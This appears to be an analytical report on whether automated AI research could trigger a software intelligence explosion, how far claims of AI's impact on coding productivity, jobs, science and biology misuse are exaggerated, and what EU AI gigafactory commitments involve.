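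A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings. If each doubling takes 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the index rises 14 points a year, real tasks would lag behind the benchmarks by less than two years. But Naam reports that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the lag may be getting longer. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell whether that will continue.

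## Whether automated research would speed algorithmic progress

If AI systems take over AI research, the rate of algorithmic progress may change. Better algorithms would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find further improvements. Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips doesn't grow. But each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

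Automating AI research could create a very large workforce. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. Running costs might be much higher at first, though. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand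 people.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Eth and Davidson describe the balance between workforce and difficulty with one number, the returns to research, r. When the total research ever done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

To double efficiency, total research therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in proportion to efficiency, the workforce has doubled in the meantime. The length of each doubling relative to the last is then

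2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 112 days | 162 days |
| 1 | 1 | 150 days | 300 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 days | 4.4 years |

At r = 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 200 days. That can't happen, because r has to fall as algorithms approach physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. A value below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress can still be fast. At r = 0.7, progress slows down from the start, yet efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months.

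### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over by looking at human research. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily,

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's central estimates of r, which were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Most of these figures describe how much computation it takes to train a system or solve a problem, whereas the feedback argument depends on how much research a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, after allowing for post-training and new capabilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because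 past researchers had ever more chips to experiment with. Chan and colleagues cite later work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9.

The estimate of r depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If research effort triples each year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives r = 1. Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain gives 2.1, and Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold gives 0.6 to 3.6. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that replacing the threefold rate with the tenfold one should raise estimates of r several-fold. By this formula, it only about doubles them, because r depends on the logarithm of the rate. The tenfold rate may also be recent, in which case it should be compared with recent growth in research effort, which may have been faster too.

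Scale dependence lowers r. If some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the formula attributes gains to researchers that they couldn't have made on a fixed set of chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, and Forethought accepts that it "could very plausibly block" an explosion. With Ho's tenfold rate, r would fall from 2.1 to almost exactly 1.

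After weighing both corrections, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how far additional labour can replace that compute. They assume that algorithms improve at the rate

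θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ allows for duplicated work. F combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how easily one can replace the other.

When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how far research effort can rise. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in F and the number of researchers grows 100-fold. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5, and in that case adding more researchers could never double it.

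Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests no bottleneck. But testing an idea for a larger model may take a larger experiment, so they also ran a version that counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. That version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

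The near-zero estimate is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression that counts experiments. With training compute held fixed, the estimate reflects only how the number of employees varied with relative prices and contains no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong". Both versions also rest on only 27 observations, many with estimated wages.

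The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need. If anyone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, researchers could run a great many experiments of that size. But if a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest model, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments, because they make the experiment and the largest model more powerful in the same proportion.

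Eth and Davidson also argue that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is a good reason to expect more progress from a given set of chips, but a constant thousandfold saving in compute wouldn't remove the limit those chips put on progress. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

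### Compute for training

A fixed set of chips also limits the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, includes an appendix on what this means if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Researchers usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. The appendix compares this with an extreme alternative:

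C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000 under either formula. If automated researchers improve the algorithms enough to raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, capability rises tenfold under the usual formula, but under the alternative it doesn't change until the company also has more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for experiments on such small models, and the truth is probably between the two formulas. AI researchers might also find methods suited to a fixed budget.

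A company also can't use a new generation of AI researchers until it has trained them, and the longest training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, so that each generation would arrive sooner but improve by less. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

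### Data and the division of work

Forethought doubts that a shortage of data would stop an acceleration, because software progress includes learning more from the same data and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers now pay experts for demonstrations and build training tasks out of existing software, but AI systems that surpass the experts will have to produce better examples themselves. They will also lack training material on methods that AI has just invented, whereas current models learned about the transformer from millions of posts and programs written by people.

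Forethought expects these problems to lengthen an intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. At r = 1.3, each doubling takes 0.85 times as long as the last, and this ratio stays the same if every doubling takes 50 percent longer. If the slowdown factor instead grew by 20 percent with each doubling, the ratio would rise to 1.02 and progress would no longer accelerate.

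There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Economic models usually allow for some duplicated work, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work and then combine their results.

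Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work together productively, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual calculation with r still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

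Nobody has measured how fast this technology improves. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy starts with the same knowledge and can read every experiment log. But copies of one model also share its biases, so a large team may explore fewer ideas than its size suggests. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work.

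In another appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test that METR ran on the NanoGPT speedrun. An AI agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. METR estimates that human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, and spending more on one run isn't the same as adding agents that work in parallel. Still, the test suggests that agents use up the easy ideas quickly.

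### How strong the feedback is now

Comparing r with 1 is the right test only if research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. It would if AI systems did all the research, but people still do much of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case in which the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking without reaching zero. The model omits limits on compute for training and experiments.

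Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, instead try to measure each link in the feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or compute, if

r × (response of capability to efficiency) × (response of research effort to capability) > 1

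They take r to be 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among published models, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by e adds the same number. Each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

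Cunningham and colleagues have no good measurement of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which puts the strength of the whole feedback loop at 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength is probably lower.

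The rate of algorithmic progress is one of the inputs, so an error in it could overturn this result. Changing only this rate, from threefold to Ho's tenfold, raises the strength to 1.2. But when training compute grows 4.1-fold, a tenfold software gain at 6.5 points for each factor of e would imply that the index rises about 24 points a year, and it has been rising by about 15. The table therefore adjusts the points for each factor of e so that the total is always 15, and keeps the fourfold productivity gain and the threefold growth in research effort.

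| Yearly software factor | r | Points from multiplying efficiency by e | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.87 |

The loop's strength stays below 1 across Ho's whole range, so the finding is less sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress than to the other inputs. If research effort had doubled each year instead of tripling, the strength in the tenfold row would be 1.2. If Claude had made staff twice as productive instead of four times, every figure in the last column would be half as large.

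The 9 percent is also an average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If research effort had doubled over the latest four points alone, the increase per point would have exceeded the 15 percent threshold. So the loop may be closer to sustaining itself than the average suggests.

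Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, total efficiency can at most double. AI might also improve much more at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, than at most other work.

### What the companies report

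AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their research. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, cite both figures as evidence of rapid automation. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give the final share.

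All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude took over 26 percent of a fixed set of tasks and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could complete at most 1.35 times as much work. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

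Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, measured changes to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It found that contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. These figures cover a single software project, not research as a whole.

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the pace of progress itself. It implies a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times, much less than the fourfold productivity gain that staff had reported months earlier with weaker models, though a shortage of compute could keep progress from rising as much as productivity. We also can't infer from a 1.7-fold speed-up whether the loop can sustain itself, because that would require the pace to keep rising without more staff or chips, and AI companies have been adding both.

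## Whether claims about AI's impact are exaggerated

People can do their own tasks much faster without their whole company advancing at the same rate. This may be why Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain than METR found in the pace of the company's research. Many disputes about AI's impact arise from this kind of gap, when someone treats evidence that a model is capable, or that people work faster with it, as proof of a much larger effect.

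A claim that AI will change the economy, science or crime depends on four steps, and each can fail.

| Step | Typical evidence | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets a higher score | Benchmarks | The developer trained the model for the test |
| The model does a real task reliably | Trials in workplaces or laboratories | Real tasks are longer and messier than test questions |
| People finish more work | Products released, experiments completed | Other parts of the job take as long as before |
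| The economy or society changes measurably | Earnings, employment, health | Nobody uses the extra output, or something else caused the change |

A model that gets each stage of a ten-stage task right 95 percent of the time will complete the whole task correctly only about 60 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. Algorithmic progress is even less directly connected to social effects, because reducing the compute needed for training only lets developers build a better or cheaper model.

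### Twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so by this measure the company reached its goal.

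AI was probably responsible for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the April 2026 level of use. The same approach gives an average gain of about 22 percent over all the months since developers started using AI. Two alternative methods give 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate a gain that grows with use. The 1.46 estimate could also be too high, since developers may use AI more when they have more work to do.

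The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The downside was in code review, where the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out code that is hard to maintain.

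He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. When developers adopted AI, output rose 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. They also stress that none of their checks measured the value of the extra code. The claim that AI doubled this company's productivity is therefore exaggerated, although some gain is likely.

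In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains further towards a finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

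| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

For the same developers, someone could report a seventeenfold gain by counting lines of code or a 30 percent gain by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at a given stage, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only about 26 percent.

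They also found that new apps became more common on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces they studied. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves. That could matter, since 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build it with AI.

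The amount of code AI writes is an even weaker guide to output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output by only 3.6 percent.

Sceptics often cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI. The trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools in large, mature projects, and it fits the small gains that He and colleagues found in old code. The result is out of date as a general claim about programming in 2026.

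### Company earnings

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those who use AI at work, 80 percent said it had made them more productive. But only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any improvement in their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling it up rose from 38 to 44 percent.

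This is a fair objection to promises of quick profits, but poor evidence that AI has no economic value. The 37 percent includes every organisation with any effect, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled in each one. A large hidden increase seems unlikely, because the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6 percent. Companies may also have passed their savings on to customers, who would then benefit without any rise in company earnings.

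Both figures are based on opinions. Few respondents can know what their company would have earned without AI, and people can misjudge their own productivity. He and his colleagues cite studies of early coding tools that developers liked but that had little or no measurable effect. In addition, 72 percent of the roughly 1,500 McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI were executives or senior managers.

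The survey provides a clearer test of one prediction. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share reported a reduction. Still, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 percent.

### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

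The 19 percent figure compares employment changes in two groups of occupations and does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost. In a summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists explain that young workers' employment fell about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew about 10 percent in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent. Growth in the other occupations accounts for nearly half of that gap. If some young people took less exposed jobs because the exposed ones had stopped hiring, the calculation counts them twice, as a loss in one group and as growth in the other.

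The cause is disputed. When the first version appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Higher rates make companies cautious about hiring, which hurts new graduates first. A policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR mentions other studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing doesn't show whether AI or interest rates were responsible, because rates rose sharply in 2022 and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

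Later data suggest that interest rates don't fully explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remained when they controlled for exposure to rate increases and for remote work, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

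But the economists don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they set up the analysis. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, all studies of this type relate employment trends to a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, so they can only show that the two are correlated.

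AI probably explains some of the weaker hiring of young workers, but nobody has established how much. The evidence so far doesn't support claims that AI has caused mass unemployment or that interest rates alone explain the weaker hiring.

### A discovery and a dispute over who made it

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the United Nations that AI could soon bring "profound progress" on "diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". The same day, the company published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Amodei wrote on X that the finding "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

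Anthropic asked about 950 AI agents to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, the agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic estimates that such a search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

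Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". Amodei's wording was tentative enough to be defensible, but researchers have so far found only a promising pattern in DNA.

The claim that Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own" drew more objections. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes documents that support his account of long involvement. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent that included the enzymes. Another scientist, Seth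 Shipman, said that many people in the field knew of them.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, and that Claude's main contribution was connecting the enzyme with a set of RNA molecules and a protein. Mestre says his group had made that connection more than a year earlier but hadn't published it. On this evidence, Claude wasn't the first to find the system, though it may have been the first to find it without help from people who already knew about it.

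Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and suspects that Anthropic used them to train later models, though he acknowledges he can't prove it. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see those conversations. In an interview reported by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre also objects to calling the work autonomous, because Anthropic set a narrow problem and gave the agents data that experts had already processed.

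If Claude found the system independently, the result is good evidence of its ability, even though someone else found it first. But the result would add less to biology than the announcement suggested, and outsiders can't currently check whether Claude found the system independently.

Anthropic's next announcement, in November, had stronger laboratory evidence. Its team used Claude to look for relatives of the main protein in vaults, hollow particles of unknown function found in animal and plant cells. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and helped choose 44 genes, which the researchers put into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. Anthropic says Claude's help cut the time to purify vaults from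 three days to 90 minutes, but it also says some of Claude's suggestions led to useless experiments.

Outside scientists disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) summarizes their comments in Hungarian. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, says it is hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of Anthropic's huge resources. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician, thinks the work relied on ordinary laboratory experiments at least as much as on AI. The results haven't been peer reviewed. Mestre has complained that this project also resembles his work, and Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analyses.

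None of this is evidence about curing diseases. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who works on biology at Anthropic, told Tech Brew (2025) that the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early clinical trials, so it was "too early to call it". Using AI to design a drug also leaves dozens of later steps unchanged. Anthropic notes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where people can check results quickly, such as mathematics.

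The same post claims that Claude can design small proteins that bind to a target at least as well as the best published designs. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds that Claude had access to competitors' entries in four of the six contests, though it was told not to start from existing designs. Amodei's forecast about disease could still come true, but it relies on speeding up early research, and the slowest parts of the process come later.

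### Novices in a biology laboratory

Claims about misuse can be exaggerated in the same way. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, so researchers worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous organisms. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

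Of the participants with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. That was four people against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference in completion. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of a novice's chances.

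The trial is strong evidence against inferring laboratory skill directly from benchmark scores, because its analysis was preregistered and independent judges assessed the results. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is small, especially now, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Effects that studies can miss

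Studies of new technology often end too early to measure its full effect. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, developers produced 1.51 times as much three months after adopting AI and 1.99 times as much after nine months. A study that stopped at three months would have found only about half the nine-month gain. Similarly, companies invested heavily in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, but productivity rose only after they had reorganised work and trained people.

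Any disappointing result can also be explained by a lag, so anyone who offers that explanation should say how long the lag will last and what will change in the meantime. The flat McKinsey figure is compatible with a lag of a few years, but that explanation will become less convincing if the figure stays flat while companies spend far more on AI.

Averages can hide large effects on small groups. Total employment shows no sign of trouble in the Stanford data, yet a 22-year-old looking for work in an occupation exposed to AI may face a much worse market than in 2022. An average across software companies would similarly combine firms with mostly new code and firms that maintain old systems, where AI seems to help less.

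Better models can also make a careful study obsolete before it is published. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and commits by 40 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised releases by 30 percent and commits by 180 percent. Newer models therefore increase finished output, but by much less than their gains on individual tasks suggest. This could change if models learn to do the work that now slows people down. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its code review to AI, without knowing the long-term effects.

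### Who gains from each kind of error

AI developers have financial reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion when it announced the enzyme discovery, according to The Irish Times. Consultants also benefit from claims of large but unrealised gains. McKinsey's report describes a gap between individual productivity and company profits. It recommends redesigning workflows, which is the kind of work McKinsey sells.

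But the same developers can gain from understating other effects. An AI company would rather the public blamed interest rates than AI for graduate unemployment, and the economists who proposed that explanation work for Google. Developers may also play down misuse, since evidence of danger makes regulation more likely. Employers have incentives in both directions, because blaming AI for layoffs can make a struggling firm look modern to investors and denying AI's role can avoid a dispute with staff.

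Critics have interests too. Mestre's academic credit depends on having found the enzymes first, and he is a co-inventor on the patent filing. Researchers who study AI's effects get more attention when those effects are large. But large claims don't come only from people with something to sell. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publicised a call from sixteen Nobel laureates, other economists and AI researchers to prepare for an economic transformation.

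A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, though a self-interested claim can still be true. Kauderer-Abrams's caution about drug development is more informative coming from Anthropic than it would be from a rival. Demirer and colleagues used internal data from Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and still found that most of the gain disappeared before release.

Access to evidence matters more than motive, because the companies hold most of the records that could settle these disputes. Anthropic, for example, hasn't published the exact prompts it gave its agents in the enzyme search. With those prompts and the agents' full logs, independent biologists could check whether the agents reasoned their way to the pattern or started with knowledge that pointed to it.

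## What public AI projects commit to, and what better algorithms change

Governments are planning AI computing centres that will still be in use in the 2030s, without knowing whether better methods will cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2 or 10 each year. Faster progress makes some of what they buy more useful and some of it obsolete sooner.

### What governments are building

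EuroHPC JU, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers, runs the largest of these programmes. It oversees 19 AI factories, which give researchers and companies access to its supercomputers and help in using them. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment in the factories at €2.6 billion.

In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven much larger centres, called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets their minimum sizes, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Participating countries must at least match the EU's funding.

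| Per site | Medium (4 planned) | Large (3 planned) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100 equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind the most powerful AI factory, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, so a medium gigafactory could start out hardly any larger. The EU's total contribution could reach €5 billion, but only the €1 billion for phase 1 is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. EuroHPC JU expects more than another €20 billion from private investors (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

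EuroHPC JU will own the supercomputer it is buying for the Dutch AI factory, but not the gigafactories, which consortia led by companies will build and run (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Public bodies will buy computing time from them at an agreed price for five years, spending at least €40 million a year for the first phase of a medium site. If an hour on an H100 equivalent costs €2, that pays for full-time use of about 2,300 chips, less than a tenth of the site. The operator must try to provide one undivided block of chips for very heavy work, such as training a large model, but doesn't have to guarantee it.

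EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a deadline of 3 December 2026 for bids for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. The winners have up to 18 months from signing to start operating, so payments would run until about 2033. But a Polish industry group, cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*, found that a data centre takes about 49 months on average to complete, including about 25 months waiting for permits and other decisions. Bidders will therefore need sites where most of the waiting is already over.

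Eighteen of the 27 EU governments have pledged about €3 billion in total for AI gigafactories, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico. The Dutch government declined, saying it preferred to expand AI infrastructure flexibly rather than tie itself to a large advance reservation. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

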